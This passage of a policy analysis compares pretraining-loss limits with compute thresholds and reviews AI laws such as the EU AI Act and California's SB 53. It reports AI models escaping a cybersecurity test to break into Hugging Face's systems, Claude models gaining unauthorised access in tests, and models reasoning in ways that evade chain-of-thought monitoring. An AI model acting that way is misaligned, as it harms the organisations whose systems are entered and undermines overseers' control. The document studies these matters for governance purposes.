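| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. As 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) points out, a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

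The index is Anthropic's own, but its scores for GPT-4.5 and o1 are within a point of Epoch AI's. thezvi draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would barely have slowed that progress.

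Even so, loss is informative about models with similar post-training. Ivanov estimated how much capability can grow while loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted

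ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability. Mertens and colleagues attributed only 32–45% to training compute, but their sample was much larger and more varied, and they used a different test.

At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other data. This makes OpenAI's choice of code as a test set somewhat less concerning, but OpenAI could still have started training on much more code in 2026.

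If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. A gain of 20 ECI points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov is not sure the ratio would hold for closed models, especially under a cap. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training and inference, so capability at fixed loss would probably rise faster.

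Kaplan also raises this shift of effort as an objection, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to make a model behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to oaoage, Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

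Continued progress in pretraining also creates a safety risk. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to supervise by reading it. Loss does seem to track this particular capability well, though changes in a model's design can increase it further. For example, OpenAI's Astra model is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. A limit on how low loss can go would therefore address a real danger even if general capability kept growing. However, it might lead to models with worse habits whose reasoning is easier to read, and nobody has shown which danger is greater.

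Kaplan's counter-proposal is to track three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on them with OpenAI and other companies, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers. These three are more closely tied to the harms that matter than loss is, but they are harder to measure precisely. A capability score depends on which tests are chosen and how hard the testers try, and measuring how much AI speeds up research requires estimating how fast the work would have gone without it.

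### Gaming and unused progress

The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that companies could manipulate loss. According to oaoage, a developer could alter the figure by changing how it organises training or formats the test. 凤凰网科技 adds that this could make a model's loss worse without making the model any weaker, so the developer would give up almost nothing by avoiding the limit.

Under a loss limit, developers benefit from a bad score, which is easy to get. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, much of which has little to do with what makes a model useful or dangerous. It is also an average of logarithms, so a few terrible predictions can raise it a lot. A compute threshold is much less exposed to this problem because, as Heim and Koessler point out, less compute means less capability when the methods are the same.

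Zach Stein-Perlman, who would rather cap compute, says in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that it is surely easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily do this on purpose for a given dataset, but thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest having technical auditors read the pretraining code and data to look for manipulation. The auditors could also give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would probably catch obvious cheating, and the rules could then be improved.

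Honest changes are harder to judge. A company might switch to training its models to predict several tokens at once, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or use data that makes ordinary prediction worse in a way that is hard to undo. Any of these could raise the measured loss, and there might be a good technical reason for each. An auditor would have to decide what counts as gaming, and Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone to do it. (Larsen and colleagues see less difficulty in comparing companies, since a reasonable third party could put together a shared test set.)

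A loss limit also lets companies discover better pretraining methods that they are not allowed to use fully. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused methods an overhang. The methods could leak or be stolen, and then help someone who ignores the limit. If a company broke the limit, or if everyone agreed to relax it, capability could jump towards the level it would have reached without the limit.

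Compute thresholds have the opposite weakness, because companies use every better method immediately and models under the threshold become more capable. A loss limit holds back the capability gained this way, but the compute needed to reach the limit still falls, so each year more organisations could afford to train a model at or beyond it. A regulator would have to check all of them.

Larsen and colleagues do not think this overhang makes the proposal bad. The proposal would do net harm only if the faster progress later outweighed the time gained. There might be no sudden jump if companies lifted the limits gradually or not at all. The overhang would also be somewhat smaller under Pachocki's proposal than under a cap on all capabilities, since companies could still use what they learn about post-training. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well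 as large pretraining runs.

They worry more that current pretrained models may already be good enough. Post-training alone might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the loss limit. They still support a limit with a reasonable third party in charge, mainly because it would slow development somewhat and set a standard that companies could extend. They rank it below other proposals for slowing AI.

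### Proving a loss value

A claim about loss is much easier to check than a claim about training compute. Once a developer has fixed the weights and the inspector has fixed the test set, anyone with both can recompute the loss. This takes one forward pass over the text, at about two operations per parameter for each token. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and a test set of 10 million tokens, that is 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP, about a five-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. Eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation would finish in about 42 minutes. Hardware noise would change the last few digits, but the differences don't build up from step to step as they do in training.

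A developer could have its model's loss verified without handing over the weights. Secure hardware could hold the weights and a secret test set, measure the loss, and sign the result. A zero-knowledge proof would give stronger assurance, and Liang and colleagues have already used such proofs for other scores of finished models. Keeping the test set secret would also make it harder for a developer to make its model do badly on that text in particular.

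What the proof would establish is narrower than what a limit needs. Let E be all the ways of running the model or briefly retraining it, and L(e) the loss under one of them. The measured loss is one member of this set, so

lowest L(e) over E ≤ measured loss

A loss measurement shows that a model can predict text at least that well. Enforcing a rule that forbids a loss below 0.70 requires showing that the model can't do better than 0.70, and no single measurement can show that. Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem, but a complete account of a training run does put an upper limit on its compute.

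The inspector also has to know which model to measure. Pretraining loss is measured on the pretrained weights, but companies release models whose weights have since been changed by post-training. A valid proof about the pretrained weights is therefore useless without evidence that the released model came from them, and getting that evidence raises the same difficulties as verifying a training run. A developer could also choose not to submit a model. Inspectors can look for large training runs because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but a model's loss leaves no trace outside the computer that holds it. A loss limit would therefore still depend on tracking compute to find the models.

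Although a developer can calculate a run's FLOP in advance, they can only forecast its loss. But forecasts from smaller runs are fairly accurate when methods stay the same, and the developer can measure loss during training and stop before reaching the limit. Enforcing a loss limit with a chip would be harder. A chip can count operations whatever program it is running, but to measure loss it would have to identify the model inside the program and test it reliably.

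Even a proof of the lowest possible loss would not show which abilities a model with that loss would have. After OpenAI published its curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in a comment quoted by thezvi that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's own forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 covers loss but not capabilities.

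## What happened when laws adopted compute thresholds?

No government has adopted a limit on pretraining loss, but several have adopted compute thresholds since 2023. Europe's threshold soon covered far more models than officials had in mind when they chose it. The threshold in the main American rules is ten times higher, and some of the strongest models of 2026 fall below it. California's AI safety law did not require a serious incident to be reported, although the compute threshold was at most part of the reason.

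### What each law counts and requires

| Rule | Figure | Revenue condition | What crossing it triggers | Who can change the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, test and reduce risks | European Commission | Duties apply since August 2025 |
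| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large developers | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million a year | Safety framework and incident reports | Legislature | Amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 |

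President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came first. It required companies to report their training plans, how they protected a model's weights, and the results of safety tests. It also covered very large computing clusters. It set a much lower threshold for biological models in an attempt to cover specialised systems that are dangerous at a small scale. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department finished its rule for regular reports.

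The EU's threshold is the easiest to correct. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes two levels. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users, or change the threshold without a new law.

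In California, the FLOP count alone determines whether a general-purpose model is a "frontier model". The legal definition, given in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, it has no explicit rule for synthetic data or for the compute used to train a teacher model.

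The law defines a frontier developer separately from a frontier model, which leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with the same amount. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it appears to qualify as a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer. In Europe, the second company would become a provider under the one-third rule for modified models.

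According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, face the most demanding duties.

New York adopted the same two figures when it amended the RAISE Act, but set a different deadline for reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts New York's deadline at 72 hours, while California's depends on the severity of the incident. Rijo puts California's at 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

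Illinois has enacted a third state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of light duties, but a transparency law must also specify who it covers. If its compute threshold is wrong, regulators will lack information about the models they failed to anticipate.

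### Too many models in Europe, too few in America

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the Commission named only two models in its public explanation that the threshold would cover, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, as Rijo reports, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, from 12 developers. The true number was probably higher, since companies also train models they never announce.

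A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models had therefore become much less selective within 18 months, yet it would still have missed a model as strong as DeepSeek-R1. Raising the threshold would have excluded weaker models but made it even less likely to cover another model like R1.

Before California passed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Such thresholds might miss a small model that helps people design malware but cover a large one that only does business analytics.

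No publicly known model had crossed the American threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the executive order. In September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the order's thresholds for either models or computing clusters. The first model that Epoch AI identified as one that may have exceeded 10^26 was Grok-3, in February 2025.

People who followed SB 53 expected its coverage to grow. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could bring in more models and developers. The yearly review of the definitions was partly meant to keep the law from covering too much, but the problem reported so far is that it covers too little. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP, including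 some that advanced the frontier.

Anthropic may still have duties under SB 53. If it has trained even one model above the 10^26 threshold, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it would need a safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model, so Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without one, even if that model was more capable than a rival's model above it.

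Nobody outside the companies can say how many models exceed 10^26 FLOP today. Under these laws, developers measure their own models' compute and usually keep the result secret. Outside estimates, such as Vladimir Nesov's for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, have been too unreliable for a state official to use in deciding which duties apply.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one already public and one unreleased, broke out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a California hearing, describes the incident. After the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised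 access to other organisations' systems.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" is easy to misread here because the duty to report depends on two separate tests.

The incident has to involve a frontier model, which means one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also has to be a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

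- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The bill tracker PolicyRisk summarises a catastrophic risk as a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

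The Assembly committee's account of the Hugging Face incident includes no deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds. The deception clause comes closer to applying, since it requires no injury and the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception. Whether exploiting an unknown software flaw to reach the internet counts as deceiving the developer is arguable, but the state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

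Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gives a different explanation. According to IT之家, he said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. This implies that OpenAI's models used less compute than that. That may be true, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, and outsiders can't check the claim without OpenAI's own figures.

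Even if McCandlish is right about the models, the compute threshold was not the only obstacle to requiring a report. The table shows whether OpenAI would have had to report the incident under different versions of SB 53, assuming the state is right that it was not a critical safety incident.

| Version of SB 53 | If a model involved used more than 10^26 FLOP | If both used between 10^25 and 10^26 |
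|---|---|---|
| The law as it stands | No report | No report |
| Compute line lowered to 10^25 | No report | No report |
| Serious security breaches count without injury or huge losses | Report | No report |
| Both changes | Report | Report |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would have made no difference. A broader definition of an incident was necessary, and it would have been enough if either model was above 10^26 FLOP. The incident is therefore good evidence that SB 53's reporting rule was too narrow, but weak evidence about the compute threshold until OpenAI discloses how much compute the models took.

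The same two obstacles apply to Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic's disclosure makes it more plausible that at least some of the Claude models involved were below the compute threshold, but it doesn't name the models.

### What California did next

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The case for mandatory reporting of the Hugging Face incident would have been much stronger under that definition.

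But SB 1047 also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only if the training cost more than $100 million. If McCandlish is right about OpenAI's compute, the tougher bill would not have covered the incident either. (It had a separate rule for fine-tuned versions of larger models, which might have applied if OpenAI's models were built on one.) Its main advantage on this point was that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027 without new legislation.

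Lawmakers removed a similar power from SB 53. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, changes that narrowed the bill excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology was instead given the job of recommending changes each year. Lawmakers knew this might leave gaps. The law's text, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

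After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order also set up the state's own review, with four outside experts advising the Government Operations Agency.

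The state published the results on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces its main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
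- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these recommendations sets a new compute threshold. Wider incident reporting addresses the part of SB 53 that would have excluded the Hugging Face incident at any level of compute. Testing throughout development is also relevant because one of the two models was unreleased, so a rule that takes effect only at release would not yet have applied to it.

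The proposal for baseline standards is harder to interpret. If the standards really apply to all AI companies, the compute threshold will no longer determine who must meet them. That would close the gap below 10^26 FLOP, but the state would have to keep the standards light for small companies or introduce another cut-off, most obviously one based on compute or revenue. A new cut-off would restart the argument about where to draw the line.

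A separate review by the Department of Technology covers the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell before training that it will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A compute threshold does well on simplicity and predictability, and would be easier to verify if developers had to give auditors their training records.

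California may soon have people to do this auditing. According to his announcement, Governor Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover among the basic choices California still has to make.

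### Should the line be 10^25?

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, arguing that the higher threshold can miss powerful models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

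A bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, attacked it in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his further criticism on 30 November. He argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, he said, which would give them an advantage over smaller rivals.

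The two sides disagree most directly about how much compute leading models use. If these models use 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 already covers them, and lowering it would mainly add weaker models. If many of them use less than 10^26, the existing American threshold does not cover some of the models it was meant to cover. Sacks spoke four days before McCandlish's disclosure, so he did not have Anthropic's figures.

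Both could be right about different models. Anthropic's largest model may have used well over 10^26 FLOP, and other companies may use far more compute than Anthropic for similar results. Efficiency varies so much that a single threshold low enough to cover the most efficient developers' best models will also cover some mediocre models from less efficient developers.

Total training compute for each company's leading models would settle this part of the dispute, provided every company counted it the same way. The companies would not have to reveal exact numbers, because an auditor could confirm whether each model was below 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, or above that. McCandlish has already disclosed about that much for most of this year's Claude models.

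Anthropic and Sacks also disagree about who would have to comply. Anthropic describes its proposal as one for large developers, while Sacks's warning concerns companies far below that scale. A compute threshold alone would not exclude startups from the law for long, because Heim and Koessler put the cost of the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run at only about $7 million in 2024. If the bill copied SB 53's revenue test, a startup with $50 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold without taking on the heaviest duties. Who has to comply therefore depends more on how the bill defines a covered developer than on the FLOP figure.

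Epoch AI's count offers little support for Sacks's claim so far. By June 2025, twelve developers worldwide had disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, far short of most of Silicon Valley. But the count is a year and a half old, and Sacks said "eventually". An up-to-date list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, with their revenues, would show how quickly the group is growing and how many a revenue test would exempt.

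Researchers could use Europe to test the claim about costs, because its 10^25 threshold has no revenue condition and its duties have applied since August 2025. If rules at that level seriously harm smaller developers, some of them should have spent a large share of their budgets on compliance, kept models out of Europe or trained just below the threshold. The comparison would be imperfect because the European duties differ from those in the American proposals. It would also have to include American companies, since many already face the European rules when they sell there.

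The outcome in Congress could also affect California, because the Department of Technology's recommendations must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that another federal proposal, a revised FRONTIER Act released in November, would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

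In October, Anthropic also told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). A court could act on evidence about what a model had done or could do, but the state would first have to find out about the model, which again depends on which developers have to report and what they have to report.

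The case for 10^25 also needs evidence that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are dangerous enough to justify the extra rules. General capability scores suggest that some of these models are strong, but tests of their skill at cyberattacks or biology would be the best evidence. OpenAI may already have an answer for cyberattacks, because it knows whether the two models that broke into Hugging Face took more or less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

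## What is an imperfect stand-in good enough for?

A compute threshold misses dangerous models that took little compute and catches harmless ones that took a lot. How many of these mistakes are tolerable depends on what happens to a model once the threshold catches it, which differs among the four main uses of compute limits.

| Use | Cost of missing a dangerous model | Cost of catching a harmless one |
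|---|---|---|
| A filter that selects models for testing | Nobody has to test the model before release | A round of tests and some paperwork |
| A ceiling on training | The model is legal to build | Nobody gets the model's benefits |
| A limit verified between states | One country gains a dangerous capability without breaking the treaty | Lost research, and perhaps a false accusation |
| A rule built into chips | The chip runs the job and alerts nobody | The job stops, possibly with no way to appeal |

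### Choosing which models to test

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. Twenty models are above the compute threshold, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The threshold catches 60% of the dangerous models (6 of 10), and 30% of the models it flags are dangerous (6 of 20).

That record would be terrible for a final verdict, but it is useful for deciding which models to test. Someone testing models at random would need 20 tests on average to reach a dangerous one, while someone testing only flagged models would need about three. The 14 harmless models that are flagged go through some tests and then go on sale. The serious failure is that nobody tests the 4 dangerous models that are not flagged. The tests also make mistakes, and if they detect 80% of the dangerous models tested, the whole process catches only 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of all the dangerous models.

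Suppose a lower threshold would flag 60 models, 9 of them dangerous. The share of dangerous models caught rises to 90%, and the share of flagged models that are dangerous falls to 15%. The 40 extra tests find three more dangerous models, or about one for every 13 tests. The extra tests are worth running if missing a dangerous model does more than 13 times as much harm as a test costs, which is surely true of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

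Heim and Koessler defend compute as a filter on practical grounds. A developer can easily calculate it before training starts, in time to tighten security around the weights, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer who evades the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, and the price of a large run keeps most small developers below it.

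The alternatives do worse on these points. Capability tests track risk more closely, but they come late and are easier to game. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure effective compute, and outsiders might need a company's trade secrets to check it.

As a general rule, Heim and Koessler say, a crude measure should trigger only duties that are cheap to meet or reversible. For example, a developer above the threshold might have to guard the model's weights closely until tests show that the model is harmless. Other regulators already use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough ecological assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

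Some of this case has weakened since 2024. Heim and Koessler thought post-training was unlikely to let models skip several generations of compute scaling. OpenAI's o3 has since outscored GPT-4.5, which had much more pretraining. That skips only one generation, but one is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Transformer argues for a two-stage system in which compute determines which models developers have to test, and only the test results can justify restrictions. Without the compute filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model. Transformer expects this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and would put many startups out of business. In the invented example, testing every model would take 180 more tests to find 4 more dangerous models, or 45 tests for each.

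In 2026, Joshua Achiam objected to standards based on FLOP, and Yonadav Shavit, who designed the scheme for re-running parts of a training run, replied that such standards protect small developers. Shavit's point holds as long as small developers can't afford to cross the threshold, but a fixed threshold protects fewer of them as compute gets cheaper. The compute for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, and Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $2 million by the end of 2028. A revenue test protects small developers more directly, but it also exempts those with dangerous models.

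The filter also gets worse as methods improve, and the people running it may not notice. Suppose 20 of the 200 models in the invented example are above the threshold every year, while better methods make more models dangerous, especially smaller ones.

| Year | Dangerous models | Dangerous models above the threshold | Share of dangerous models caught | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
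|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30% |
| One year later | 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| Two years later | 40 | 14 | 35% | 70% |

A regulator who tests only flagged models can see the last column but not the one before it. The number of dangerous models that escape testing grows from 4 to 26, yet testing appears to be succeeding because a larger share of the tested models turn out to be dangerous. By the second year, even a filter that ranked models perfectly could catch only half of the 40 dangerous models, because it selects only 20.

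As an inexpensive precaution, the regulator could also test a random tenth of the models below the threshold. In the example, those 18 tests would find 0.4 dangerous models on average at the start and 2.6 two years later, so the regulator could see that the threshold was out of date.

### Repairing the filter

The obvious fix is to revise the threshold regularly, either by official decision or by a formula set in law. Heim and Koessler wanted US officials to consider a change at least every couple of months.

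It is less obvious which way the threshold should move. It has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to keep covering the same dangerous capability, but it should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to keep finding capabilities that nobody has seen before. A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long. Transformer suggests raising the threshold if one generation of models turns out to be safe, which fits the second purpose.

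A formula such as "divide the threshold by three every year" is easy to apply, but estimates of the right divisor range from about 2 to 50. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests having an expert panel base the rate on observation instead of a forecast. The panel would keep a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. If a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 2 × 10^24, the panel might divide the threshold by five. The adjustment always comes late, however, because at least one efficient model has to get past the old threshold first.

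A threshold can also move with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model at any given time. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve. However, one company's decisions would then change other companies' duties. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-tenth rule would cover a model trained with 10^26. If another company then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26 and the first model would no longer be covered, even though it was no safer than before. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law would apply to them.

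Adding a capability trigger would help with models like DeepSeek-R1, which was below the European compute threshold but close to the best in the world. Transformer notes that some versions of California's SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, and calls this clause "a bit of a fudge". But somebody has to test the models below the threshold to find the capable ones, and the threshold was supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

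A cheap general benchmark could help find dangerous models below the compute threshold. Suppose that in the invented example it flagged 20 of the 180 models below the threshold, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones. Fully testing those 20 and the 20 models above the threshold would find 9 dangerous models, as many as the lower compute threshold found with 60 tests. But developers who wanted to avoid the full tests would have a reason to make their models score badly on the benchmark.

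A rule can cover companies instead of individual models. Any company that spent more than a set amount on computing would have to assess all its strong models, even those that took little compute. Such a rule would cover the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and it would suit an industry in which three companies have produced nearly all the record-setting models. It would miss an efficient newcomer, the kind of developer regulators are likely to know least about.

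### Counting a company's research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed company-level proposal. It would verify a slowdown by measuring how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job, with the chip-hours, user, model and data involved. It would then separate work that could advance capabilities from work that could not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, work on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

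This avoids several problems with counting one model's training compute. The company has to log every run, whether progress comes from a single huge one, from reasoning training or from a thousand small experiments.

But the accounts depend on separating capabilities work from other work, a distinction that Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define precisely. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so they count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. A company could still mislabel capabilities projects or run them on outside computers. As a partial check, it would publish descriptions of about 30 projects labelled non-capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that category, the chance of including at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If they used 1%, it would be 26%. Someone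 would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to show a change from 66% to 20%, but not to rule out a forbidden training run. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 6% of its chip time over 90 days, almost twice the European threshold.

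A smaller share of compute also isn't necessarily a smaller amount. If the company's total compute grew by a factor of 3.3, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old one.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure how capable the best models were becoming and adjust the required shares to correct for what the compute limits miss. Lifland and colleagues call these rules imperfect proxies for the goal of lowering risk, and would eventually prefer limits based on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors.

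Another of their options uses a model's age as a stand-in for its capability. Companies could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could prove a model's age fairly easily if it had to file a digital fingerprint of the weights with an outside body when training ended. Deciding which uses count as AI research would again take judgement.

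Companies could eventually support their accounts with stronger evidence than logs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute in what people can verify now or soon. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, researchers want to make it possible to prove, for example, that certain chips are only running models and not training them.

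| Repair | What someone could prove or check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Revision by formula | The new threshold, and whether a declared run stayed below it | How fast methods are improving |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | The compute of the leading models, if companies open their records | How far behind the leaders danger begins |
| Capability trigger | That a particular set of weights got a particular score | Whether the test was good enough, and what score is too high |
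| Rules for companies | Revenue, computing budget and number of known chips | Which of a company's models need full tests |
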